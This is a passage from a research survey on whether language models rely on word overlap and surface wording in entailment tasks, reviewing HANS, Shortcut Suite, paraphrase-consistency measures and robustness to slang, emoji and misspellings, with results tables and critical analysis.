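| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

All four models answered "entailed" to nearly everything in HANS. Because HANS has no items with low overlap, this result alone could reflect either the overlap heuristic or a habit of always answering "entailed". The MNLI scores rule out the habit, because always giving one answer would score about a third on a balanced three-label test, and these models scored 67% to 84%.

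BERT's few successes were uneven. It correctly labelled 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none of the pairs that swap subject and object. It recognised about half the time that a clause after "if" or "unless" is not asserted, but never that the main clause is not asserted either. Another researcher's tests had shown that the same version of BERT matches verbs to their subjects well, so McCoy and colleagues concluded that it probably had the grammatical information but had not learned from MNLI to use it for inference. Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on HANS to nearly 100%.

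BERT still fails in this way when newly trained. *UNMASK* (2026) trains it on MNLI in the standard way and reports accuracies of 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items in HANS. The HANS figure has a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so models trained in the same way can differ a lot on HANS while scoring alike on MNLI.

People find HANS harder than ordinary pairs. McCoy and colleagues kept 95 crowd workers who passed simple control questions and rejected 105 others. Those 95 averaged 76% on HANS, compared with the 92% other researchers had reported for crowd workers on MNLI. They scored 75% on entailed items and 77% on non-entailed ones, so they were not following the overlap heuristic. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97%.

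Replacing sentences with a formal representation of their meaning does not necessarily remove the word-overlap cue. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that models trained only on abstract meaning representations, which are graphs of who did what to whom, favoured the "entailed" label on HANS even more than models trained on text. This may be because the graphs for "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" share most of their symbols, so a model can match symbols instead of words.

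### Shortcut Suite and the need for both columns

The models in the 2019 experiment had all learned the task from MNLI. Chat models instead receive the task as a written instruction. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight of them with a collection they call Shortcut Suite. It covers six cues. Three are the HANS heuristics, with 3,000 pairs each. The other three are changes to a balanced sample of 3,000 MNLI pairs:

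- **Negation:** the hypothesis gains a true but irrelevant clause, such as "and green is not red".
- **Position:** the premise or hypothesis gains a phrase such as "and red is red", repeated five times, at its start or end.
- **Style:** a program rewrites the premise in the manner of the Bible.

The changes are meant to preserve the label. With a direct question and no examples (zero-shot), GPT-4 got 85.6% on the unchanged pairs, 54.3% with negation, 67.4% with the repeated phrases and 70.0% in Bible style. The negation result is hard to interpret because the added clause introduces the word "not", lowers the overlap, and makes the hypothesis partly about something the premise never mentions. A reader could reasonably call such a pair neutral.

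The HANS items are a clearer test. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on entailed items, then on non-entailed items. The last column is balanced accuracy, the mean of all six figures, which is 50% for any program that gives the same answer to every item.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 | 90 |
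| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 / 97.7 | 88.6 / 48.6 | 77.9 / 47.2 | 74 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9 / 96.2 | 57.9 / 73.9 | 48.8 / 75.9 | 68 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.5 / 83.8 | 58.6 / 58.3 | 67.5 / 40.2 | 63 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 99.0 / 42.2 | 99.7 / 6.0 | 95.9 / 0.8 | 57 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 66.9 / 40.7 | 61.6 / 53.8 | 77.8 / 34.9 | 56 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 76.9 / 40.0 | 72.8 / 46.4 | 60.6 / 25.4 | 54 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 75.4 / 41.7 | 82.4 / 25.5 | 79.4 / 14.6 | 53 |

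GPT-4 and the 2019 BERT model score almost the same on MNLI pairs, at 85.6% and 84%. On the non-entailed HANS items, however, GPT-4 averages 84.5% and BERT averages 12%.

Accuracy on the non-entailed items is not enough to judge a model. On the constituent set, Mistral-7B got 75.9% of these items right, close to GPT-4's 80.0%, but it got only 48.8% of the entailed items right, compared with GPT-4's 96.7%. Mistral avoided errors on the non-entailed items partly because it answered "entailed" less often than GPT-4 overall. Yuan and colleagues found the same tendency on the unchanged MNLI pairs, where Mistral chose "neutral" far too often.

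The answer format adds to this effect. The prompt that Yuan and colleagues print offers three labels, two of which count as "not entailed", so random guessing would get 67% of the non-entailed items right and 33% of the entailed ones. Against these baselines, Gemini-Pro's 48.6% and 47.2% are worse than they look, and part of Mistral's 75.9% is due to the answer format.

LLaMA2-13B showed the opposite pattern, accepting nearly every hypothesis in the subsequence and constituent sets, much as BERT did. It also leaned towards "entailed" on ordinary pairs, so its failure on HANS may come from both the overlap heuristic and a general preference for that label.

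The same kind of error appears outside entailment. Yuan and colleagues asked the models whether pairs of sentences were paraphrases. On ordinary question pairs, GPT-4 scored 73.7% and Gemini-Pro 75.9%. On PAWS, a set built by scrambling word order so that non-paraphrases share most of their words, GPT-4 scored 64.2% and Gemini-Pro 47.4%.

### What solved examples change

Yuan and colleagues also showed each model three solved examples from MNLI before the question, a method called few-shot prompting. In another condition they asked for an analysis step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), and in a fourth they did both. Balanced accuracy on the HANS items, in percent, was:

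| Model | Direct question | Three examples | Step by step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90 | 91 | 91 | 90 |
| Gemini-Pro | 74 | 74 | 70 | 66 |
| Mistral-7B | 68 | 70 | 75 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 63 | 59 | 65 | 69 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 57 | 58 | 57 | 53 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 56 | 51 | 59 | 64 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 54 | 57 | 53 | 55 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 53 | 50 | 54 | 53 |

The MNLI examples made several models answer "entailed" more often without making them much better or worse at telling entailed items from non-entailed ones. On the constituent items, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 96.7% for entailed items and fell from 40.2% to 9.3% for non-entailed items, so its balanced score for that set moved by less than a point.

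With the examples, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGLM3-6B both accepted almost every HANS hypothesis, but probably for different reasons. LLaMA2-70B scored 57.8% on the ordinary MNLI pairs, so it was not giving the same answer to everything, and its behaviour fits the overlap heuristic. ChatGLM3-6B scored 35.6% on those pairs, about what always answering "entailed" would score.

The kind of example matters more than whether examples are given. In a further experiment with GPT-3.5, Yuan and colleagues drew the examples from the same sets as the test items, so the model saw pairs in which high overlap did not mean entailment.

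| Examples shown to GPT-3.5 | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 69.5 / 83.8 | 58.6 / 58.3 | 67.5 / 40.2 | 63 |
| from MNLI | 93.3 / 38.7 | 91.3 / 23.3 | 96.7 / 9.3 | 59 |
| from the test's own kind | 86.3 / 90.3 | 81.7 / 56.3 | 82.3 / 35.0 | 72 |

Overall, the matched examples clearly helped the model compared with no examples, although Yuan and colleagues conclude that they left it worse off. Accuracy fell only on the non-entailed items in the subsequence and constituent sets, by 2 and 5 points. On the entailed items in those sets it rose by 23 and 15 points, and in the lexical overlap set it rose on both entailed and non-entailed items.

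### Step-by-step reasoning as a remedy

Yuan and colleagues report that step-by-step prompting notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. In one of their main examples, LLaMA2-13B's accuracy on non-entailed constituent items rose from 0.8% to 41.7%, but its accuracy on the entailed items fell from 95.9% to 53.9%. The model went from labelling almost every item as entailed to answering more or less at random.

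Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised balanced accuracy by about one point on average across the eight models. Mistral-7B gained 7 points and LLaMA2-70B gained 3, while Gemini-Pro lost 4. GPT-4 improved from 80% to 94% on the non-entailed constituent items but fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on the non-entailed subsequence items. The prompt helped more on ordinary MNLI pairs, where Mistral-7B rose from 49.4% to 69.6%.

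A model can still match words when it writes out its reasoning, because it can do the matching in the written steps. One premise says that the manager near the professor recommended the bankers, and the hypothesis says that the professor recommended them. Gemini-Pro restated the premise correctly, but then wrote that the hypothesis expressed the same idea and that the two sentences were syntactically identical, and concluded that the premise entailed the hypothesis.

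Yuan and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of the reasoning. They ran a separate entailment classifier over the steps of each explanation and marked the explanation as inconsistent if any two steps seemed to contradict each other. For most models, fewer than half the explanations passed. The measure seems unreliable on the items that matter here, the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, where GPT-4 got every answer right but only 11.3% of its explanations counted as consistent. A good explanation of why a hypothesis does not follow has to state both the premise and the hypothesis, and the classifier may well flag the contrast between them as a contradiction.

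These results all come from 2023 chat models that were given an extra instruction. They do not show how well it works to train a model to reason at length before it answers, which is a much stronger intervention.

### Do larger models rely on overlap more?

Shortcut Suite claims that larger models rely on shortcuts more, with or without solved examples, unless they reason step by step. Its evidence, mainly from the LLaMA2 family, is weaker than the claim. With a direct question, the 70-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on the non-entailed items of all three sets, and only the 13-billion model did much worse. With MNLI examples, accuracy on non-entailed items fell steeply as size increased. On the subsequence items, for instance, it was 59.5% for the smallest model, 12.4% for the middle one and 3.1% for the largest. But the smallest model also rejected many true hypotheses, and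 its balanced accuracy was only 57%, against 58% for the middle model and 51% for the largest.

The LLaMA3 results are similar. With a direct question, the 70-billion-parameter model correctly answered 11.1% of the non-entailed constituent items and the 8-billion-parameter model 40.1%, but their balanced accuracy over the three sets was nearly the same (71% and 72%). With step-by-step prompting, the larger model had the higher balanced accuracy, 75% to 69%.

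In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found the reverse pattern on HANS. They tested three sizes of Llama 3.1, up to 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models. All scored poorly without examples in the prompt. One example helped a great deal, gains tailed off after three or four, and larger models then did better than smaller ones.

The two studies used HANS in quite different ways:

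| | Shortcut Suite | *Lost in Inference* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | tuned to follow instructions | base models, trained only to predict text |
| Examples | three, from MNLI | a varying number, from the benchmark under test |
| Answer | the model writes one of three labels | the more probable of two letters, A or B |
| Score | entailed and non-entailed items separately | one accuracy for both |

The source of the examples probably explains most of the disagreement. HANS examples show a model that there are two labels and can show that full overlap may go with either. MNLI examples are more likely to support the overlap rule. This explanation fits GPT-3.5's rise from 59% to 72% when Yuan and colleagues switched from MNLI to HANS examples. A larger model that learns more from its examples would learn the rule from MNLI pairs and its exceptions from HANS pairs.

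In a balanced test, overall accuracy does not change when a model simply answers "entailed" more often, so such a shift cannot be mistaken for a failure of large models. But a score of 75% could mean 75% on both kinds of item, or 100% on one and 50% on the other. Madaan and colleagues' poor zero-shot results may also be weak evidence about inference, since a base model given no example has to guess what the lettered format requires.

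HANS has been public since 2019, so a model might have seen its items in training. Madaan and colleagues searched the training text of two of their own models for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in the test. They found little or nothing from HANS, but they did not check other companies' training data.

### Measured overlap as a predictor of accuracy

Another approach is to leave a test set unchanged, measure the overlap, and see whether accuracy varies with it. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, did this with five collections of sentence pairs in which at least one sentence contains a metaphor. They also had Cohere's Command R+ model rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally. They measured the distance between premise and hypothesis as the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, so a larger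 distance means less overlap. The accuracy figures are for Qwen2.5-72B with step-by-step prompting.

| Collection | Original: distance | Original: accuracy | Rewritten: distance | Rewritten: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 6 | 95.4 | 24 | 88.6 |
| IMPLI | 12 | 95.0 | 35 | 87.6 |
| FLUTE | 24 | 87.5 | 37 | 86.7 |
| Fig-QA | 27 | 85.2 | 36 | 80.6 |
| Meta4XNLI | 101 | 90.5 | 108 | 88.6 |

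The rewriting increased the distance and lowered the accuracy in each collection. The two collections with the smallest distances also have the highest scores. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length influence the models more than metaphor does. Meta4XNLI, the only collection of naturally occurring sentences, is an exception to the trend, with by far the largest distance but the third-highest score.

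The correlation between overlap and accuracy cannot show that the model uses overlap as a cue. With less overlap, a model that matches words should do worse on entailed pairs and better on non-entailed ones, so average accuracy over both kinds tests neither prediction. Rajaee and colleagues could detect the heuristic in BERT because they separated its answers by label as well as by overlap.

The highest scores are evidence against the heuristic. Figurative-NLI's false pairs replace a verb with its opposite, and IMPLI's annotators kept as many of the premise's words as they could when writing false hypotheses. As in HANS, the false hypotheses in both collections closely resemble their premises, so a word matcher would accept them, but Qwen got 95% of the pairs right. A more likely reason for these scores is that two sentences that differ in one word are easy to compare, because only that word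 matters.

Besides changing the overlap, the rewriting made sentences longer and changed the meaning of some. One premise called a woman Chanel's muse, but the rewritten version said she worked as a model, so the hypothesis "She was Chanel's muse" no longer followed. Qwen correctly rejected the hypothesis, but its answer was scored as an error against the original label.

The pattern also does not hold for every model. On Fig-QA, the four smallest models did better after the rewriting reduced the overlap. Gemma-4B, for example, rose from 70.9% to 78.2%. The difficulty of the metaphors apparently mattered more for these models than any help from shared words.

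Measured overlap is more useful for finding out how well the heuristic does on a test. The overlap-only rule did little better than guessing on the hard version of *SEA-NLI* but still scored 54% on the normal version, even after filtering. A good score on the normal version is therefore weaker evidence of inference than the same score on the hard version.

### Where accuracy stands

GPT-4's balanced accuracy of 90% on HANS was well above the crowd workers' 76% and not far below the linguists' 97%, although the people judged a different sample. Almost all its errors were on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent items. Some of these errors may be defensible under the usual definition of entailment. In one pair that Yuan and colleagues print, the premise is "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor" and the hypothesis is "The judge knew the lawyer". The hypothesis does not strictly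 follow, but a typical reader might think it likely.

For newer models there are recent scores on related tests. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), three models that companies offer as online services have these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 80.1 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 88.5 | 57.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 85.6 | 63.6 |

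RTE is a two-label test from the PASCAL challenges. ANLI is a three-label test for which people wrote hypotheses until one fooled a model, so its items are hard for many reasons besides overlap.

These figures don't show whether a model follows the overlap heuristic. BERT scored 84% on MNLI in 2019, higher than all three results in the MNLI column, but failed HANS. MNLI scores also have a practical ceiling. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the pairs Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found all of them open to interpretation. HANS has less of this problem because its labels follow from the templates.

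Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2025), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, report results for each label on another controlled test, the diagnostic set of the SuperGLUE benchmark. Of its 1,104 pairs, 460 are entailed. Llama 3.2, a small model from 2024, had an F1 of 64% on entailed pairs and 54% on the others. The larger Phi-3 Medium was almost even, at 77% and 76%. Vega v2, which led the ranking on SuperGLUE's ordinary entailment test, had 57% and 18%. Its overall accuracy was 43%, and always answering "entailed" would give 42%. Like BERT, it hardly distinguished entailed pairs from the others on a controlled test, despite a top score on a standard one.

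In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) argues that language models do well on inference data like their training data and worse on other data, which he takes as a sign of pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. The entailment experiments he cites tested BERT and related models, as well as Llama-2 and Mistral. They support his argument for those models, but GPT-4's results on HANS show that it does not hold for every model.

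Models that reason at length before answering have become common since Yuan and colleagues ran their tests, but none of the studies above reports these models' accuracy on entailed and non-entailed HANS items separately. The best evidence on HANS is still GPT-4's 2024 result, 90% when asked directly with no examples. It would be surprising if the strongest models of 2026 did worse, but the low scores of LLaMA2 and BERT are not a good basis for predicting their accuracy.

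## Rewording the premise or the hypothesis

HANS keeps every word of the hypothesis in the premise and varies whether the hypothesis follows. In rewording experiments, researchers instead take a pair whose label they know, rewrite the premise, the hypothesis or both so that the label should still hold, and count how often a model's answer changes.

### Paraphrase consistency

Comparing accuracy before and after rewording can hide most of the changes, because a model that newly fails ten items and newly solves ten others keeps the same score. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, therefore measure paraphrase consistency directly. Let t be the chance that a model is right on a randomly chosen wording of one problem. It is right on two such wordings with probability t², and wrong on both with probability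 (1 − t)². Averaging over all problems gives:

consistency = average of [t² + (1 − t)²]

Two models can have the same accuracy and very different consistency:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on 100 problems | right on every wording of 80, wrong on every wording of 20 | right on 80% of the wordings of each problem |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Value of t | 1 for 80 problems, 0 for 20 | 0.8 for all |
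| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 |

Model A fails on problems that it cannot solve in any wording, while Model B can solve every problem in some wording and makes errors only because of the phrasing. An ordinary test has one wording per problem, so it cannot distinguish the two models.

Model B has the lowest consistency possible at its accuracy. The minimum is 1 − 2a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, which comes to 0.50 at 50% accuracy, 0.68 at 80% and 0.905 at 95%. A consistency of 0.90 is therefore good for a model with 80% accuracy and impossible for one with 95%. To compare models that differ in accuracy, one can divide the observed disagreement by the largest possible disagreement:

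wording share = (1 − consistency) ÷ 2a(1 − a)

The wording share is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. Srikanth and colleagues derive this quantity as the proportion of variance in correctness that comes from paraphrasing.

### Entailment pairs from 2023 and 2024

Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, built the PaRTE set from the first three PASCAL challenges. They reworded the sentences with a program based on the language model T5 and discarded any rewording that shared too many words with the original. Crowd workers then judged the remaining 2,449 rewordings for grammar and meaning and rejected 45%. Verma and colleagues checked the surviving pairs and dropped 52 more, about 4%, because the label might no longer hold. That left 1,126 pairs, with a reworded premise in 402, a reworded hypothesis in 602 and both in 122.

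They trained four models on MNLI and asked GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, a direct question. The last column below shows the wording share, calculated from their figures. All values are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Answers changed | Wording share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 54.0 | 54.7 | 15.3 | 31 |
| BiLSTM (reads words in sequence) | 51.6 | 51.2 | 16.7 | 33 |
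| BERT | 72.1 | 72.6 | 9.5 | 24 |
| RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) | 83.8 | 82.6 | 8.0 | 29 |
| GPT-3 | 80.9 | 79.1 | 10.1 | 32 |

Accuracy hardly changed, because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The older models changed about twice as many answers as RoBERTa, but the five models differ much less once the older models' low accuracy is taken into account. BERT, not RoBERTa, then depends least on wording.

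RoBERTa changed 5.5% of its answers on pairs it had got right and 20.9% on pairs it had got wrong. Many of the changes were probably on pairs where the model was undecided and a small difference could change its answer. Verma and colleagues found no meaningful difference between entailed and non-entailed pairs. A model that relied on overlap would switch mostly from "entailed" to "not entailed" when the overlap fell, but their figures don't show the direction of the changes for each label.

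In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) reworded only the hypothesis and used only pairs that the model under test had labelled correctly. The language model Flan-T5-XL wrote rewordings until the model under test had judged ten of them to entail the original hypothesis and be entailed by it. Two annotators also read 100 rewordings and accepted 99%.

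A pair counted as changed if any of its ten rewordings altered the model's label. Six models trained on MNLI changed their labels on 11% to 17% of MNLI pairs, 13% to 24% of SNLI pairs and 31% to 57% of ANLI pairs. DistilBART, a compressed copy of BART, changed its labels more often than BART did in every set.

These rates are not comparable with PaRTE's. If 12% of pairs have at least one change in ten tries, the rate per rewording could be anywhere from 1.2% to 12%. But Arakelyan and colleagues' check makes each change harder to blame on a poor paraphrase, because the model has classified the two hypotheses as equivalent and then given them different labels for the same premise. Its answers therefore conflict even if the paraphrase is poor. The conflict is not quite a logical contradiction, because textual entailment requires only that a hypothesis be most likely true, and a chain of likely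 inferences can lead to an unlikely conclusion.

Srikanth and colleagues had crowd workers reword problems from two tasks related to entailment. In one, a model decides whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, and the workers reworded the extra sentence. In the other, a model chooses the better of two explanations for a pair of events, and the workers reworded both explanations. This produced 7,782 paraphrases of 1,000 problems. One of the researchers checked every paraphrase, and three other people checked a sample of 100, with high agreement.

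RoBERTa, their most accurate model, had a consistency of about 0.9. A small version of GPT-3 with 36 solved examples in its prompt was about as consistent as a RoBERTa trained on thousands. Consistency kept rising with more pretraining text, though most of the gain came early.

On three of the four sets of problems, RoBERTa was less consistent on human paraphrases than on 7,295 machine-written ones. Studies that use only machine paraphrases may therefore understate the inconsistency. But the human paraphrases were also looser. Srikanth and colleagues accept "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a rewording of "The man got a discount", since both sentences support the same conclusion about his smiling. The two sentences don't mean the same thing, and the added information may cause some of the extra inconsistency.

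### New words in the same positions

Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, replace a noun, verb or adjective shared by the premise and hypothesis with the same new word in both. This deliberately changes the meaning, so they avoid the difficulty of preserving it. For example, "A yellow dog is running in a field near a mountain" entails "A yellow dog is running outdoors", and the entailment still holds when "teenage" replaces "yellow" in both sentences. The label, sentence structure and overlap between the sentences stay the same.

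Models trained to fill in blanks proposed the replacement words. Zgreabăn and colleagues kept a replacement only if the proposing model found it at least as likely in context as the original word, it belonged to the same word class, and it did not already occur in the sentence. They kept pairs with at least 20 variants. In a final check of 300 variants, they rated 91% of those from SNLI and 98% to 100% of those from MNLI as good, and every variant kept its label.

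The word matcher gives the same answer to every variant, so any change in a model's answer must come from its reaction to particular words. Zgreabăn and colleagues tested 17 models trained on entailment data, plus Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B with six solved examples. Accuracy on individual variants was close to accuracy on the originals. They then counted an original as solved only if the model was right on at least a set share of its variants. Most models matched their ordinary accuracy only when that share was below about 50%, and no model matched it above 58%. Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that the models generalise poorly.

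The threshold is a poor guide to consistency, though. With 20 variants per problem, model B above would keep its 80% score up to a threshold of about 75%, higher than for any model in the study, yet no model with 80% accuracy could be less consistent. A third model could be right on every variant of 70 problems in 100, and on 60%, 30% and 10% of the variants in the remaining three groups of ten. It would also average 80%, and its threshold would be only 60%, but its consistency would be 0.89. A threshold near 50% therefore shows that some problems have mixed results, but not how many.

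Zgreabăn and colleagues also scrambled the letters of the replacement word in some variants. Accuracy was lowest on these variants at lenient thresholds and highest at the strictest ones. A model has probably learned no associations for a nonsense word, so it treats all such variants alike. Real words may reduce consistency because the model uses what it has learned about them, such as which activities are likely for a dog. That information is part of meaning, even when it is irrelevant to the inference.

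### Emoji, slang and fillers

A model can also fail on a rewording because the new words never reach it. A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into units from a fixed list, and words can be lost at this step. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026) separates these failures from failures on words that the tokeniser handles but the model has not encountered in entailment data.

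The study makes three changes to SNLI and MNLI pairs. The slang condition uses informal wording, such as "gonna" for "going to". The emoji condition replaces nouns and verbs in both sentences with emoji. The filler condition adds one expression, such as "deadass" or "no cap" (both slang for "seriously"), to the end of the hypothesis. The table gives accuracy on SNLI in percent. "Retrained" means the training data included informal copies of some pairs, and "cleaned" means a program turned the text back into standard English first.

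| Model | Original | Slang | Emoji | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | 89.1 | 88.0 | 80.9 | 80.2 |
| ELECTRA-small, retrained | 89.4 | 89.1 | 84.7 | 89.4 |
| ELECTRA-small, cleaned | 89.1 | 88.9 | 88.7 | 82.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.1 | 92.8 | 85.1 | 89.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, retrained | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 92.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, cleaned | 93.0 | 93.0 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.9 | 87.3 | 83.0 | 86.3 |

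ELECTRA's tokeniser has no emoji in its vocabulary, so it replaces each one with the same "unknown" symbol. This symbol appeared in 93.6% of the emoji pairs. Retraining recovered only about half of the loss, because training cannot restore words the tokeniser has deleted. Cleaning the text first recovered nearly all of it.

RoBERTa's drop in score on emoji seems to come from unfamiliarity with them, whereas for ELECTRA the emoji were missing altogether. Aluguvelly attributes RoBERTa's drop to its tokeniser as well, because it breaks emoji into fragments. But that tokeniser can encode any character, and after retraining the model scored 92.7% on emoji, about the same as on ordinary text.

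Both tokenisers handle the fillers, and retraining removed the whole loss. The model seemed to treat the extra word as content. With a filler, ELECTRA labelled 14% of entailed pairs as contradictions, compared with 4% with emoji. Cleaning helped much less than retraining, which is odd because Aluguvelly reports that the cleaning program removes every filler. The cleaned text should then match the original, and accuracy should return to 89%. The program may be missing some cases or leaving something behind.

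Part of the emoji loss may come from correct answers to pairs whose meaning changed. The same emoji stands for "man", "boy" and "guy", so a premise about a man and a hypothesis about a boy can become identical, which turns a contradiction into an entailment. GPT-4o-mini's 4.9-point loss on emoji could include many such pairs. It lost only 1.6 points on fillers, which don't have this problem.

### Reworded benchmark questions

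Two larger studies reword questions instead of entailment pairs. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of 52,935 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and 34 models answered them. On average, a model gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models did worse on the paraphrases than on the originals, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU, but the ranking of the models barely changed.

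The study checks its paraphrases only indirectly. The number of distinct answers rises as paraphrases are added, and the paper takes this as a sign that the wordings differ while the meaning stays the same. But adding a paraphrase can never lower that number, and one that changed the question would raise it too. The researchers plan manual checks for later work. A better sign is that average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, so quality did not decline along the list.

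Memorization is another possible cause of the lower scores. All six benchmarks have been public for years, and a model that has seen a question in training may recall the answer only when the wording is familiar. The paper raises this possibility, but with six benchmarks it finds no statistically significant link between a benchmark's age and how much rewording lowers scores.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use stricter checks in *Same Question, Different Answers*. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. A program removed paraphrases too close to the original, a language model judged whether each remaining one asked for exactly the same information, and an entailment model had to classify the original and the paraphrase as entailing each other. People then judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92%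 to 98% of cases.

The 13 models in the study write free answers instead of choosing from a list. Average accuracy fell by a few points at most on nearly every benchmark. But for up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the verdict on most wordings, and up to 47% of questions got conflicting verdicts on different wordings. The 47% figure has the same weakness as the rates Arakelyan and colleagues report, because it grows with the number of paraphrases.

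Verdicts can also change without any change in what the model gets right, because answers to the factual questions are judged correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-3.5 answered 9.1% correctly in the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote over the wordings. Its verdict changed on 21.8% of questions. At most 15.9% (9.1 + 6.8) of questions can have involved a correct answer, so on at least 5.9% the model must have moved between a wrong answer and no answer.

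On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every model lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points averaged over all wordings, from a small Qwen model with 63% accuracy to GPT-4.1 with 94%. This uniformity is surprising, because stronger models should probably lose less if sensitivity to wording caused the losses. A simpler explanation is that a few percent of the paraphrases left out a detail needed for the solution, which would fit the 2% to 8% of pairs that the human judges rejected across the four benchmarks. But Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several judges left their conclusions unchanged, so bad paraphrases are unlikely to explain all of the losses.

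### Misspellings in the three ionic-liquids models

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested the three models of the ionic-liquids experiment, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and several others. They changed the spelling of a tenth of the words in questions from four benchmarks on reading, common sense and mathematics. In one condition they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and in another they swapped two adjacent letters. In a third, they inserted fillers such as "um" and left the spelling unchanged. The table shows average accuracy on the four benchmarks in percent, and the loss in percentage points.

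| Model | Clean text | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | −9.3 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5 | −14.7 | −8.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | −12.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | −14.6 | −15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | −11.2 | −12.9 |

Gemma is clearly the best of the three small models here, but it was the worst in the ionic-liquids experiment, behind Llama and Mistral. Gemma also came first in the 34-model study of reworded questions, averaging 79% accuracy against 61% for Llama and 40% for an older Mistral-7B. Its low scores on ionic liquids are therefore more likely to come from something about that test, such as its subject or select-all format, than from weak general ability.

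The two experiments agree a little better on sensitivity. Llama was the model that lost points in every reworded condition of the ionic-liquids experiment, and here it loses the largest share of its accuracy under both kinds of misspelling, 21% with wrong keys and 23% with swapped letters. Gemma loses 15% and 21%, and Mistral 19% and 22%. The differences between models are small for swapped letters. Gemma had gains from rewording, but misspelling only lowered its accuracy.

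Fillers changed the accuracy of the small models by at most about two points on any benchmark, but lowered ELECTRA's by nine. Models have evidently become more familiar with informal style, but misspellings still lower their accuracy. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the tokeniser, which breaks a misspelled word into unusual fragments. These fragments carry the wrong content and draw the model's attention away from other words. When Zhu and colleagues restored both the correct content and attention on GSM8K, Llama, Mistral and Gemma recovered 45% to 71% of the loss. Restoring attention alone lowered accuracy further in Llama, Gemma and the fourth open model, Qwen3.5-9B, while Mistral's result was inconclusive.

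The results on mathematics need careful interpretation because some misspellings change the question. If a letter swap affects a number, 48 can become 84, and no reader could tell what the original was. Among problems that the open models had solved without misspellings, 77% of answers became wrong when the swap affected a number, compared with 33% otherwise. Some of the answers marked wrong after a number swap may be right for the new question.

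GPT-5.4 lost more with reasoning on than off, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that longer reasoning spreads early errors. They tested it on only 100 items per benchmark. Under wrong-key errors, the two modes differ by 5.7 points over 400 items, roughly two standard errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, reasoning clearly did not remove the loss.

### From a changed answer to a surface cue

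Sarkar and Saha infer from changed scores that their models rely on linguistic cues. The studies above give several other reasons why an answer can change.

The paraphrase may have changed the meaning. Crowd workers rejected 45% of PaRTE's machine paraphrases, and 4% of the pairs built from the accepted ones had doubtful labels even though the sentences seemed equivalent. Newer paraphrasing models are better, but human judges in Faghih and colleagues' study still rejected 2% to 8% of the pairs that had passed three automatic filters. Since many studies report changes on 8% to 15% of items, errors of this size could account for a good part of the effect. When paraphrases are checked by machine, an entailment model that favours shared words may reject the rewordings that would best test the effect of word overlap.

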